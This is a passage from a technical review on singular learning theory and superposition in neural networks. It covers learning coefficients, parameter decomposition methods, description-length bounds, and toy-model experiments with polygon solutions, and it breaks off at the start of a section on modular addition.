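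However, the learning coefficient depends on the loss over the whole training set, so a direction that matters on even a few inputs is not exactly free. Suppose that moving a parameter by w from 0 raises the loss by w² on a fraction p of inputs and has no effect on the others. The average loss rises by pw², so the parameter can move by √(ε/p) in either direction before the average loss rises by more than ε. Suppose also that ε is 0.0001 and the parameter can range from −1 to 1. If it matters on every input, it can move by 0.01, and specifying that restriction takes 6.6 bits. If it matters on 1% of inputs, it can move by 0.1, which takes 3.3 bits. If it matters on 0.01% of inputs, it can move by 1, which takes no bits because that covers the full range.

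Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* by asking how precisely one must specify a part of a network. The number of bits needed grows with the logarithm of how often the network uses that part, so a rarely used circuit takes fewer bits to specify at a finite loss scale. In the limit ε → 0, however, each parameter in the example counts in full, even if it rarely matters.

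Separate vectors could also restore the additivity on which the modularity argument depends. Suppose that one circuit is active on each input, and that the output depends only on that circuit's parameters. If circuit t is active on a fraction p_t of inputs, the behavioural loss is

L_B = p₁L₁(θ₁) + p₂L₂(θ₂) + … + p_T L_T(θ_T)

The terms have no parameters in common, so the learning coefficients add, as they do for two unconnected modules. This holds even if the circuits share every neuron. Their directions in parameter space don't have to be at right angles, as long as they are linearly independent, because a linear change of coordinates multiplies all volumes by the same factor and leaves λ unchanged. But if an inactive circuit still affects the output, its parameters enter the other circuits' terms and the loss no longer separates.

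### Recovering circuits from toy networks

To see whether trained networks divide in this way, researchers have developed methods that split a network's parameters into a sum of vectors. Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. It starts with a set of candidate vectors, called components, each as large as the network's whole parameter vector, and adjusts them by repeating these steps:

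1. Compare the sum of the components with the network's actual parameters, and penalise any difference.
2. For each input, use gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output.
3. Run the network with only the most influential components, and penalise any difference from the original output.
4. Penalise active components whose weight matrices have high rank, meaning that they involve many independent directions.

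The result should be a set of simple components that add up to the network, with only a few needed on each input.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the full-sized components with rank-one matrices. Each matrix reads one direction in a layer's input and writes to one direction in its output. An auxiliary network predicts each matrix's causal importance on the current input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). Training multiplies each matrix by a random factor between its importance and 1, and penalises any change in the output. It also penalises high importance, so a matrix should count as important only if the original network needs it. This version uses less memory, and the user does not have to choose in advance how many components are active.

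Both groups tested their methods on the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, which compress features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them. The correct answer is one vector per feature. In the table, the direction score is the average cosine similarity between each correct vector and its closest match, and the length score is the ratio of their lengths. A perfect score is 1 for both.

| Network | Attribution-based: direction | Attribution-based: length | Stochastic: direction | Stochastic: length |
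|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, could not have found the five vectors because it gives at most two components for a matrix of rank 2. But Chrisman and colleagues point out that the circuits in these networks do not share weights. Each feature has its own column in the weight matrix, so the parameter vectors are at right angles even though the features' directions in activation space overlap.

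In a harder test, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to approximate 100 functions, each of the form x + ReLU(x). (Whether this network really computes in superposition is a separate question.) They found components that each implement one function. When they removed half of the components but kept those for the active inputs, the output usually changed little. When they also removed the components for the active inputs, the error rose sharply. Some components also handled part of a second function, so removing them sometimes caused larger errors than expected.

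Using the stochastic method, Bushnaq and colleagues found 100 separate pieces in this network's input weights, one per function. The output weights split into 50 pieces, but these seemed to act as a single component that every function uses. The earlier method had divided the output weights into 100 components, which they think happened because of a badly chosen setting. If they are right, only the input weights belong to separate circuits, and the additive loss does not describe the output weights.

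Chrisman and colleagues split up gradients instead of parameters. For each input, they computed the gradient that describes how small parameter changes would move the network's output towards or away from its output for another, randomly chosen input. They then looked for a set of parameter directions that could approximately reconstruct each gradient using only a few directions at a time. They call these directions subnetworks.

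In one test, a network computed ten weighted sums of ten inputs through a five-neuron layer. The researchers designed this task so that the circuits would share weights and their parameter vectors would not be at right angles. The method found one subnetwork per input, with a reconstruction error of 6.4%, and the weights read from the subnetworks closely matched the true ones (r² = 0.92). The reconstruction error was 19% for the network with five features in two dimensions, and 32% for a network that squared each of its five inputs. The researchers attribute much of the 32% to a setting that allowed less than one subnetwork per input on average.

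Chrisman and colleagues also moved the parameters along one subnetwork at a time. In the squaring network, this mainly changed the output for the input that subnetwork handles, although large enough moves began to affect the other outputs. Moving the parameters is closer to a test of free directions than removing components is, because the same change in the weights applies to every input.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions in parameter space grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. This is compatible with Bushnaq and Mendel's limit. The gradient for one input may involve only a few directions, so a large set of overlapping directions can describe gradients efficiently. The parameters, however, have to contain every circuit at once.

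### Counting the pieces of a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split into pieces the 24 weight matrices other than those that convert words to vectors and back, and added two main features to the stochastic method. An adversary searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage, and an extra penalty discourages pieces that are important on many inputs.

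The decomposition had room for 38,912 rank-one pieces but used only 9,972. On average, 205 of these were important at each position in a text, so most of the model's parameters seem to matter only some of the time. Exceptions included two attention pieces that were important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. Many pieces had a recognisable role, such as responding to the word "it" or to the first characters of an emoticon.

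The total is lower than one might expect from a model that packs many circuits into each layer. Each of the 24 matrices has a rank of at most 768, so 24 × 768 = 18,432 rank-one pieces are always enough to write them all without using more pieces than dimensions in any matrix. The decomposition used about 54% of that number, although individual matrices may have used more than 768 pieces. A shortage of available pieces does not seem to explain the low count, because in four further runs with between half and four times as many available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, counted by a slightly different criterion.

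Bushnaq had described a similar pattern in the December 2025 write-up of the rotation experiment. He said that GPT-2 Small rarely seemed to have more rank-one circuit pieces than a layer has neurons, and doubted that any real model comes close to one circuit per weight. He called these very early results and gave no figures. He also expected much wider models to have more circuits per neuron.

Both observations may underestimate the number of circuits, because one piece can contain several. Bushnaq and colleagues give an example based on Gibson's construction, in which 64 circuits share layers of width 21. The circuits form groups of eight that share either their source or their target neurons, and the sum of each group is itself a rank-one matrix. Without the penalty on frequent use, nothing in the method would favor separating the circuits within a group. The researchers added the penalty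 partly because pieces in some decompositions had seemed to be involved in two unrelated computations.

The decomposition may also miss circuits with small effects. The original model's loss was 2.71. With only the important pieces switched on at each position, the loss was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. With all the pieces switched on, it was 2.72, so most of the increase came from switching off pieces the method had classed as unimportant.

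### When separate vectors interact

Removing pieces together tests whether free directions interact. If two pieces are unimportant on an input and do not interact, partly removing both, in any proportions, should leave the output unchanged.

The language model passed this test only partly. When Bushnaq and colleagues scaled down the unimportant pieces by random amounts, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84. Combinations chosen by an adversary's search did far more damage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, which is zero when two models predict the same probabilities, was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320.

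Interference may be part of the explanation. Suppose that 10,000 inactive circuits each shift an output by 0.001, half of them up and half down at random. Their combined effect is typically about 0.1. An adversary that removes every circuit with a negative effect leaves 5,000 positive shifts, which add up to 5. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss this possibility and conclude that requiring complete resistance to an adversary would be too strict. They therefore made the adversary use the same removals for every text in a batch, so that it could not exploit the noise on a single input.

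Random removals are more relevant to the learning coefficient, because a few harmful combinations take up little volume. But even the random test is easier to pass than the one the modularity argument requires. The method selected which pieces to protect separately at each position in the text, but a change in the weights applies at every position, so a piece that can be removed on 98% of inputs still constrains the weights through the other 2%.

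In one experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues permanently altered a single piece so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face, then measured the effect on other predictions. The edit worked but had some side effects, even though they had picked a behaviour that seemed easy to isolate. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples caused fewer side effects.

They also roughly estimated how strongly pieces interact at shared neurons, based on how much their weights overlap and how often they are important together. Most pairs scored much lower than a piece's interaction with itself. The high scores mostly came from groups of related pieces, or from a few pieces that interacted with almost everything. Modules with a small shared core would be expected to produce this pattern, but the estimate does not measure how much each interaction changes the output.

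When there are few circuits, their separate vectors also cover only a small part of parameter space. In the rotation host, the circuits' own weights account for at most 8,912 of the million dimensions in each layer's weight matrix. The other 99% include changes that would connect one circuit's neurons to another's. The original modularity argument held the parameters between modules fixed, and the version based on parameter vectors has to hold these directions fixed too until someone can count how many are free.

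## Does packing raise or lower the effective complexity of a solution?

Packing can mean three different changes to a network, and they affect its effective parameter count differently:

| Comparison | What stays the same | Effect of packing on the effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacked or packed version of one function | Function and architecture | Usually higher, once interference exceeds the loss scale |
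| Wide sparse network or narrow packed one | Function | No fixed direction, but the minimum number of bits is the same |
| Few functions or many | Architecture | Higher, unless the functions share their computations |

### A narrower network for the same function

A network that computes 10,000 ANDs, each of two features chosen from 1,000, needs 10,000 neurons if it uses one for each AND. Packing reduces the number of neurons, but Adler and Shavit prove that specifying the parameters still takes at least a certain number of bits.

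Their proof counts the possible lists. With 499,500 pairs of features, there are 499,500 choices for the first AND, 499,499 for the second, and so on, for a total of about 2^189,000 lists. Suppose Alice chooses one of them and sends Bob only the parameters of a network that computes it. Bob knows the architecture, so he can run the network on every allowed input and work out which list Alice chose. The parameters therefore have to distinguish between 2^189,000 possibilities, which takes about 189,000 bits for almost every list.

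The proof assumes nothing about the network's internal structure, so it applies with or without superposition. The unpacked network comes close to the minimum. Specifying the two inputs of one neuron takes 18.9 bits, and specifying them for all 10,000 neurons takes about 189,000. If each weight holds 16 bits, a packed network needs at least 11,800 weights, which would fit in a 109 × 109 matrix. No known construction is that compact. The one Adler and Shavit describe has about 850,000 parameters, times a constant they do not calculate.

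About 118,000 of the 189,000 bits specify the order of the outputs. If the order does not matter, the minimum falls to about 71,000 bits. Allowing errors makes less difference. For a fixed set of 10,000 ANDs in an unknown order, tested on one input per AND, a network that may be wrong on 1% of the inputs still needs about 116,000 bits, instead of 118,000.

Counting weights can be misleading here, because a weight's position also carries information. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies networks that apply the same layer repeatedly and store their weights at a fixed precision. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. Musat proves that the smallest weight norm of such a network, in suitable units, approaches K/log₂K as K grows. The logarithm appears because specifying the position of each nonzero weight takes about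 log₂K bits.

In the example, the unpacked network has 10 million weights between the features and the neurons, but only 20,000 of them are nonzero. Specifying the position of each nonzero weight takes about 9.5 bits, so a dense packed network with one-bit weights would need at least 189,000 weights to store the same information. The unpacked network therefore has fewer nonzero weights but more weights in total, and which network is simpler depends on which count is used.

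### From bits to free directions

The same count limits the volume of low-loss parameters. If ε is small enough, no parameter setting has low loss for two different lists, so the lists' low-loss regions do not overlap. Their shares of parameter space add up to at most 1, so fewer than one list in 1,000 can have a share above 1,000/2^189,000. A list's share includes all of its solutions, both packed and unpacked.

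Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, relate this volume to the learning coefficient through minimum description length, the principle that the best model gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. They construct a two-part code:

1. The sender and receiver agree on a finite grid of probability distributions, such that every distribution the network can express is within ε of a grid point.
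2. They give each grid point a code whose length is minus the logarithm of the share of parameter space within ε of it.
3. The sender transmits the grid point closest to the best fit, then the data, encoded with that distribution.

A finer grid shortens the encoded data but lengthens the description of the grid point. The best compromise is to make ε proportional to 1/n for n data points. The message is then longer than the ideal encoding by λ log n, plus smaller terms. (They also found that Pythia language models with higher estimated coefficients were generally harder to compress.)

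The smaller terms matter for packing. Ignoring logarithmic factors, V(ε) is about cε^λ, so specifying a solution takes λ log₂(1/ε) − log₂c bits. The learning coefficient λ is the number of extra bits needed each time ε is halved. The term −log₂c covers the bits that do not depend on precision, which can include most of the information about which function the network computes.

For example, suppose one ReLU neuron receives all 1,000 features, at most two of which are on, and its output is multiplied by a weight v. Its input weights are drawn at random, some positive and some negative. If the two largest belong to features A and B, a suitable bias b makes the neuron respond only when A and B are both on. Every pair is equally likely to have the two largest weights, so getting the right pair takes 18.9 bits. But all 1,002 parameters can then move slightly as long as v(w_A + w_B + b) stays equal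 to 1, so the effective parameter count is 1. With a million features, getting the right pair would take 38.9 bits, and the effective parameter count would still be 1.

### The exchange between Skalse and Murfet

The difference between λ and description length was central to a dispute about whether singular learning theory explains why neural networks generalise. Skalse (2023) argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that it does not, because solutions with a low λ need not be simple functions. Skalse's example is a polynomial with 15 parameters, in which the constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to the coefficient of x⁴, a product of five. Skalse claims that the function x⁴ has more free directions than a simpler function that fits the same data, so the model would be biased towards the more complicated one.

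The example does not quite work for a constant function. If the loss depends on every coefficient, the sum and product rules give λ = 5/2 for both x⁴ and a constant, and the logarithmic factors favour the constant. But a smaller example supports the objection, because the more complicated function has the lower λ. Let f(x) = θ(2 − θ)x⁴, with one parameter θ. At θ = 0 the function is zero everywhere, and λ = 1/2. At θ = 1 it is x⁴, and moving θ by δ changes the coefficient of x⁴ by only δ², so λ = 1/4.

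Murfet agreed in his reply that such models exist. He said that λ measures how hard it is to represent a function with the parameters of one particular model, so it is not a model-independent measure of the function's complexity and differs from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) also treats description length and the learning coefficient as separate notions of simplicity.

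In a discussion of Bushnaq's 2025 essay *Proof idea*, Murfet later described λ as a measure of how many bits it takes to refine a solution. Given a parameter setting whose loss is within ε of the minimum, specifying one within η takes about λ log₂(ε/η) more bits. If λ is 10, tightening the loss tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes about 66 more bits. This excludes the bits needed to specify the first setting, which in the neuron example include the 18.9 bits for choosing the pair.

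A narrow packed network and a wide sparse one are different models, so comparing their coefficients alone does not show which is the simpler way to compute a function. Skalse would instead look at how much of parameter space maps to each function. Skalse expects low coefficients to usually go with simple functions in real neural networks, but regards this as an additional assumption that does not follow from the theory.

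### More functions in the same network

Doubling the list of ANDs to 20,000 while keeping the same architecture raises the minimum from 189,000 bits to about 378,000. The effective parameter count should usually rise too, because it cannot be lower than the number of independent ways to change the network's outputs. In the rotation host, each circuit has an independent angle for each of its five rotations, so 250 circuits have 1,250 angles that could change the outputs independently, and 557 circuits have 2,785.

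The increase is smaller if the new functions can reuse existing computations. A lower loss may also offset it. The extra 189,000 bits equal 131,000 nats, the unit of loss in the free energy formula. With a billion data points, reducing the loss by 0.00013 nats per point would offset them.

A count of features does not measure this increase. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) calculates a layer's number of "effective features" from the entropy of the features' shares of the total activation. Two features with equal shares count as 2, and two with shares of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. If the count exceeds the number of neurons, the paper treats the layer as in superposition. The count describes how a layer divides its activations among features, so it does not measure how precisely the layer's weights have to be set.

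### Packed or unpacked in the same architecture

Isolating the effect of sharing requires comparing packed and unpacked networks with the same function and the same number of neurons, but sometimes no unpacked version exists. A host with 1,000 neurons has room for only 250 unshared rotation circuits, so it cannot run 557 without sharing. The comparison is also difficult in trained networks, where Shi and colleagues found no method that reduces superposition without also reducing what the network can do.

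When a solution has both a packed and an unpacked version, packing can free some weights and constrain others. The cube arrangement described earlier computes 28 ANDs with 14 neurons, so in a layer of 28 neurons it leaves 14 idle. If these always stay off, their 14 × 28 = 392 weights to the 28 readouts are free. However, each working neuron contributes to six readings, and the gap between a correct reading and the largest wrong one falls from 1 to 2/3. If a threshold follows each reading, the weights of the working neurons have less room to vary before an output changes. A network that spreads its circuits over every neuron, as the rotation host does, leaves none idle, so packing tightens these constraints without freeing any weights in this way.

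The complexity that interference adds depends on the loss scale ε. At ε = 0.0001, a leak of 0.005 on every input adds 0.000025 to the loss, a quarter of ε, so it needs no correction. A leak of 1/3 on every input adds 0.11, and the network has to cancel it, for instance with another weight of the opposite sign. That weight must be accurate to within 0.01, so it counts as a full effective parameter. It can be less accurate if the leak occurs on fewer inputs, and a leak of 1/3 on fewer than 0.09% of inputs needs no correction.

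Cancellation raises the effective parameter count only if the cancelling weight would otherwise be free. In an unpacked network, the same weight might have to stay within 0.01 of zero, which takes as many bits as keeping it equally close to −1/3. The cancellation can also be spread over many weights, as in the rotation host, where small negative weights between unconnected neurons cancel the average leak. Only certain sums of these weights have to be right, so the cancellation adds fewer constraints than there are weights.

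### One broad solution or many narrow ones

A local learning coefficient describes the neighbourhood of one solution. If many separate solutions work equally well, their volumes add up, but the coefficient of each stays the same. The simplest way to get an equivalent solution is to reorder the neurons in a layer, which never changes the function. Packed networks may have many more equivalent solutions than reordering produces, because each circuit can use many different sets of neurons.

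In the rotation host, for example, each circuit occupies six of the 250 neurons in a block, and there are about 320 billion ways to choose those six. The rule that two circuits share at most one neuron per block excludes some of these choices. By a rough estimate, this leaves an average of 35 bits of choice per circuit, or about 2^19,500 arrangements of all 557 circuits in one block.

As explained earlier, using the same positions in all four blocks keeps each circuit's neurons synchronised and creates extra free directions. But there are far more irregular arrangements than regular ones:

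| | Regular: matching positions | Irregular: separate positions |
|---|---|---|
| Free directions from rescaling and synchronised neurons | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Number of arrangements in one layer | About 2^24,000 | About 2^78,000 |

(The figure for regular arrangements includes those that differ only by reordering the neurons within a block.)

At ε = 0.0001, each free direction adds about 6.6 bits to the log volume, so the 3,000 extra ones multiply the volume around a regular solution by about 2^20,000. The greater number of irregular arrangements multiplies their total volume by about 2^54,000, so a Bayesian learner would usually end up with an irregular arrangement. Regular arrangements have the larger total volume only when ε is below about 10⁻¹¹, because each free direction adds more bits at smaller loss scales while the number of arrangements stays the same.

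This calculation assumes that all the arrangements have the same loss and leaves out any other differences between them. It also doesn't account for which arrangements gradient descent can reach, and only experiments can show whether trained networks have a similar choice of interchangeable codes.

### A bound from the length of a program

To take account of all solutions at once, Bushnaq's September 2025 essay for Goodfire AI uses the description length introduced earlier, which is based on the share of the whole prior that reproduces a function. Let C(w*, ε) be this length in bits for the function at any parameter setting w*, with its log-probabilities matched to within ε on every possible input. Bushnaq proves that a Bayesian learner's total expected error on N data points is at most

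C(w*, ε) + Nε + the total error of w* on the same data

The bound holds for any choice of w* and ε, and it does not require the inputs to come from a fixed distribution. It is therefore useful if some accurate network takes few bits to specify. In *Proof idea*, Bushnaq sketches how to find one for any short program:

1. A few layers of the network emulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.
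2. Other layers store the program.
3. Large negative biases switch off the unused storage neurons, so the weights attached to them can vary.

A shorter program leaves more storage unused, so more weights are free. If the sketch is right, the effective parameter count of the best solution is at most the number of parameters the emulator needs, plus a constant times the length of the program in bits. The actual count could be lower, because the network might compute the function more directly than by emulating a computer.

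The argument requires a network that feeds its output back into its input and has enough time and memory to run the program. It also assumes that some program within those limits predicts the data well. By September, Bushnaq was presenting the step from programs to networks as a conjecture that is probably false for arbitrary architectures. One difficulty is stopping unused parameters from interfering with the computation, whatever their values. Packed circuits face the same problem. So far, this difficulty has kept the constant above 1.

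How much complexity emulation adds depends on the architecture. For a network without a loop, Bushnaq expects the learning coefficient to be related to the size of the circuit that computes the function, not the length of a program. The two can be very different because a short program can run for a long time, as *deep learning is cheap solomonoff induction* points out. For example, a short loop can output the ANDs of all 499,500 pairs one at a time in a fixed order. A network that must output them all at once can't reuse a loop, so it needs weights for every output.

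The bound depends on the function, not on whether the network packs its circuits. A program for the 557 rotation circuits has to store every angle because the angles are random. If the angles followed a pattern, the program would be much shorter, and a network with a loop might then need far fewer effective parameters.

Murfet's reply to *Proof idea* describes a related way to connect programs to λ. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) places program codes in a continuous space of noisy codes, in which the machine sometimes misreads a symbol. Errors in a part of the code that the program never uses make no difference, so that part can vary freely. Murfet argues that λ at a program's code is therefore at most about the length of the code. It can be lower if the program corrects errors, because a misread symbol then has less effect.

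These bounds concern the best solution, which may be rare among all solutions. Musat examined whether random weights favour short programs in very wide looped networks. If each weight is drawn independently, either networks with small weight norms almost never occur, or almost no network ever produces output. Musat leaves open whether the first case could still favour short programs.

Training may also fail to find a simple solution that exists. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw et al., 2026) presents a training objective for transformers that rewards short descriptions. On an algorithmic task, the objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard optimisers did not find it from a random starting point.

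## What learning coefficients have been measured in networks with superposition?

Most measurements come from very small networks that store and reconstruct features. In the best-studied case, representing six features instead of five in two dimensions lowers the loss and raises the learning coefficient λ by 1.5, equivalent to adding three effective parameters. Some other results depend heavily on how researchers estimate λ.

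### Sampling around a solution

Exact coefficients exist for only a few kinds of network. For the rest, researchers estimate λ by disturbing the trained parameters and recording how much the loss rises. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced the usual method. It starts from a solution w* and n data points, and takes many small steps with three parts:

1. Move the parameters slightly downhill, using the loss on a small batch of data.
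2. Pull them back towards w* with a strength γ, so that they stay nearby.
3. Add random noise.

The estimate compares the average loss during sampling with the loss at w*:

λ̂ = (n / log n) · (average loss − loss at w*)

For example, if the loss is w² and the pull is negligible, the sampler's average loss is (log n)/(2n), so λ̂ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the average is (log n)/(4n) and λ̂ = 1/4. Both estimates match the exact values. The sampler works at a finite loss scale, since a solution with coefficient λ has an average excess loss of about λ(log n)/n.

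Lau and colleagues found the method accurate for networks without nonlinearities, whose exact coefficients they could calculate. But *From Global to Local* (2025) points out that no theorem guarantees that the sampler converges in this setting.

The estimate λ̂ can be too low if the sampler moves into a region with lower loss than w*. This lowers the average loss and can even make λ̂ negative. A smaller step size makes this less likely but requires more steps.

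The sampler can also miss weak constraints. Suppose that moving a parameter by w raises the loss by hw². The parameter should add 1/2 to λ, but the pull towards w* reduces its contribution to

(1/2) / (1 + γ(log n)/(2nh))

With n = 500, γ = 1 and h = 0.0001 (a coupling of 0.01), the contribution is about 0.008. Interference often consists of many couplings of this size, so a sampler with these settings would barely detect it.

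This may explain why the estimates of λ for polynomials in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) were below the exact value, which is (d + 1)/2 for a polynomial of degree d with d + 1 coefficients. The estimates may be low because high powers of x look much alike between −1 and 1, where all the inputs lay, so many changes to the coefficients barely change the function. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different polynomials might agree on this whole interval, but two different polynomials can agree at only finitely many points. (Those of degree 500 or more could agree on all 500 training points.)

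### Six features in two dimensions

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, made the first study of this kind. They used the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, mostly with six features and two hidden dimensions. The network multiplies the input x by a 2 × 6 matrix W, multiplies the result by the transpose of W, adds six biases and applies a ReLU:

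f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each input has exactly one active feature, with a strength drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The loss is the average squared error, summed over the six outputs.

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Chen and colleagues proved that several regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero. In the hexagon, all six columns have length 1.32 and all six biases are −0.62. A feature with strength x produces 1.74x − 0.62 at its own output, or zero if that is negative. Its two neighbours, 60 degrees away, receive 0.87x − 0.62, which is positive only when x is above about 0.71. The bias therefore blocks most of the interference, but it also sets the outputs of weak features to zero.

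The pentagon and the square represent fewer features. A network can ignore a left-out feature, or it can output the feature's average value, 1/12, on every input. These are the main solutions:

| Solution | Loss | λ from theory | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, two features ignored | 0.1111 | Not derived | 5.3 |
| Square, one feature ignored and one guessed | 0.1042 | Not derived | 5.8 |
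| Pentagon, one feature ignored | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Pentagon, one feature guessed | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

The theoretical values come from counting free directions. The network has 18 parameters, and rotating all the columns together never changes its function. In the hexagon, the other 17 directions all matter, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. The pentagon leaves the ignored feature's two weights and bias free, which reduces λ to 14/2 = 7. Guessing that feature's average requires a bias of 1/12 and weights of zero, so it constrains the same three parameters as representing the feature but reduces the loss by only a third as much.

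Networks with as many corners as features follow the same pattern, with coefficients of 7, 8.5, 10 and 11.5 for five, six, seven and eight features. Each added feature brings two weights and a bias, but no new way to change the parameters without changing the loss. The coefficient is already as high as the rotation allows, so it cannot show a separate effect of interference. In the terms of the previous section, comparing these networks is a comparison of few functions with many, not of unpacked and packed versions of one function.

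### Does the fifth feature cost anything?

The estimates suggest that λ also rises between the square and the pentagon, but the estimate for the square is probably too low. Chen and colleagues did not derive an exact value for the square because the loss curves differently on different sides of it. They do report that only rotation and changes to the two ignored features' biases leave its loss unchanged. Moving in any of the other 15 directions raises the loss, roughly with the squared distance from this set of equivalent solutions. By that count λ is 15/2 = 7.5, higher than the pentagon's 7.

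The square has the higher count because its four working outputs have biases of zero, so they respond to any positive overlap with an ignored feature, and that feature's weights must stay at zero. The pentagon's biases of −0.28 block small overlaps, so the sixth feature's weights can vary in any direction up to a length of about 0.24. If this count is right, packing in the fifth feature lowers both the loss and λ, because the negative biases that packing requires also free the weights of the feature left out. With only five features in total, the same count gives a λ of 6.5 for the square and 7 for the pentagon, so packing in the fifth feature adds one effective parameter.

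Samplers that moved away from the solution they started at could account for some of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues ran ten sampling chains from each solution and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the solution. They also adjusted the step size by hand. For the estimates during training, they used a fixed step size and n = 1,000. At that n, samples around a solution with λ = 7 have an average excess loss of about 0.048, which is larger than the loss difference of 0.042 between the square and the pentagon. Some of the estimates during training were negative.

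### When the hexagon beats the pentagon

The values for the pentagon and the hexagon are exact, so the free energy formula from earlier can predict which one a Bayesian learner prefers. The hexagon saves 0.02055 in loss per data point and costs an extra 1.5 log n. The two are equal when

0.02055n = 1.5 log n

which gives n ≈ 445. Chen and colleagues also included the prior, a normal distribution centred on zero. The hexagon has longer weight vectors and larger biases, so the prior makes it less plausible and adds about 2.75 to its relative free energy. This moves the predicted switch to n ≈ 601:

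| Data points n | Pentagon, nL + λ log n | Hexagon, nL + λ log n | Hexagon minus pentagon | Difference including the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60.5 | 62.9 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| 445 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| 601 | 86.1 | 83.4 | −2.8 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 117.1 | 106.9 | −10.2 | −7.4 |

They then sampled from the whole posterior, using ten datasets at each size, and saw the preference change from pentagon to hexagon between 600 and 700 data points, which agrees well with the prediction. Their written probability model has a factor of 1/2 in front of the squared error, but they drop it from the loss. Keeping it would move the predicted switch to about 1,300 data points, so the sampling presumably used the loss without it.

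With four features, the square had zero loss and dominated the posterior at every sample size. With five, the posterior shifted from the square to the pentagon as the data increased. So a Bayesian learner represents more features once it has enough data, even when this raises the learning coefficient λ.

### The order during training

Gradient descent also moved between these polygons, but it stopped earlier. Chen and colleagues trained six-feature networks on 1,000 data points, starting near a square. The loss stayed on a plateau for a while and then dropped suddenly as the network reached another solution. The longest sequence they observed began at a square with one switched-off corner and two guessed features, then passed through these solutions:

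1. A square with one guessed feature
2. A pentagon with the sixth feature ignored
3. A pentagon with the sixth feature guessed

Other runs ended at squares. The estimated λ rose at each transition, which Chen and colleagues took as evidence that training moves from simple solutions with high loss to complex ones with low loss. The exact values for the step from pentagon to guessing pentagon support this, but the step from square to pentagon is less convincing evidence, for the reasons above.

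They never saw training move from a pentagon to a hexagon, although the hexagon has the higher posterior probability at this sample size. The posterior therefore did not predict where gradient descent would finish. A barrier of higher loss may separate the two shapes, or the transition may just be rare.

Neubauer and Assis repeated the experiment across a range of sparsities, with 200 random seeds for each of two starting conditions. They used binary features, which a hexagon with columns of length √2 and biases of −1 reconstructs perfectly when only one feature is active. Random starts near a square seldom reached the hexagon, though a few runs suggested that a larger step size would make it more common. At a given sparsity, solutions with lower loss generally had higher estimates of λ. Neubauer and Assis warn readers to ignore the absolute values, which depended strongly on the sampler's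 settings.

These networks are tiny, but in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of model with 10,000 features, about 50 of them active at a time. A narrow network represented only some of the features, though still more features than it had dimensions, and a wide one represented them all. The width needed to represent all the features grew roughly in proportion to the number active at a time.

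Guo and colleagues give no learning coefficients, but the polygons suggest a rough estimate. If every weight of a represented feature matters and the weights of an ignored feature can vary without affecting the loss, then representing one more feature in a layer 100 wide adds 101 effective parameters. Ignoring a feature in their data adds about 0.0066 to the squared error per input. A Bayesian learner would then need at least about 86,000 data points before representing the feature was worthwhile. This estimate extrapolates from two dimensions, and the weights of ignored features may be less free to vary in a crowded layer.

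### Transition times and bottleneck width

Lakkapragada tested whether the free energy could also predict how long transitions take. In chemistry, reaction times depend exponentially on the energy needed to get over a barrier. By analogy, he proposed that the time a network takes to move from one solution to another depends exponentially on the difference in their free energies.

Lakkapragada trained 60 of the small superposition networks for 4,500 steps each and looked for sudden drops in the loss. The slope of the fitted line changed sign when he used a simpler method of detecting drops, so he called the result inconclusive. The analogy also has a gap, because the height of the barrier between two solutions can't be inferred from the difference between them. He lists measuring the barrier as future work.

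His scaling experiments gave clearer results. He trained autoencoders, networks that reconstruct their input, on 100-dimensional data that varied along only r independent directions. The narrowest layer had r neurons. The estimated λ grew almost exactly linearly with r (R² = 0.998). Each extra neuron in that layer adds 256 weights, so some increase was likely. But a layer with r neurons can represent r independent directions without overlap, so this result shows how λ changes as dimensions are added, not how it changes when more features are packed into the same number of dimensions.

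He also tested linear networks that multiply the input by two matrices in turn, with r neurons between them. Their exact learning coefficient is r(200 − r)/2. At r = 100 this is 5,000, while the curve fitted to his estimates gives about 4,440. The estimates varied with r in the right way but were about 11% too low.

### Several circuits for one task

Networks trained on modular addition are a different test because they often contain several circuits that work in parallel. These networks learn to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime p. Each circuit represents the numbers as points on a circle and can find the answer using its own frequency.

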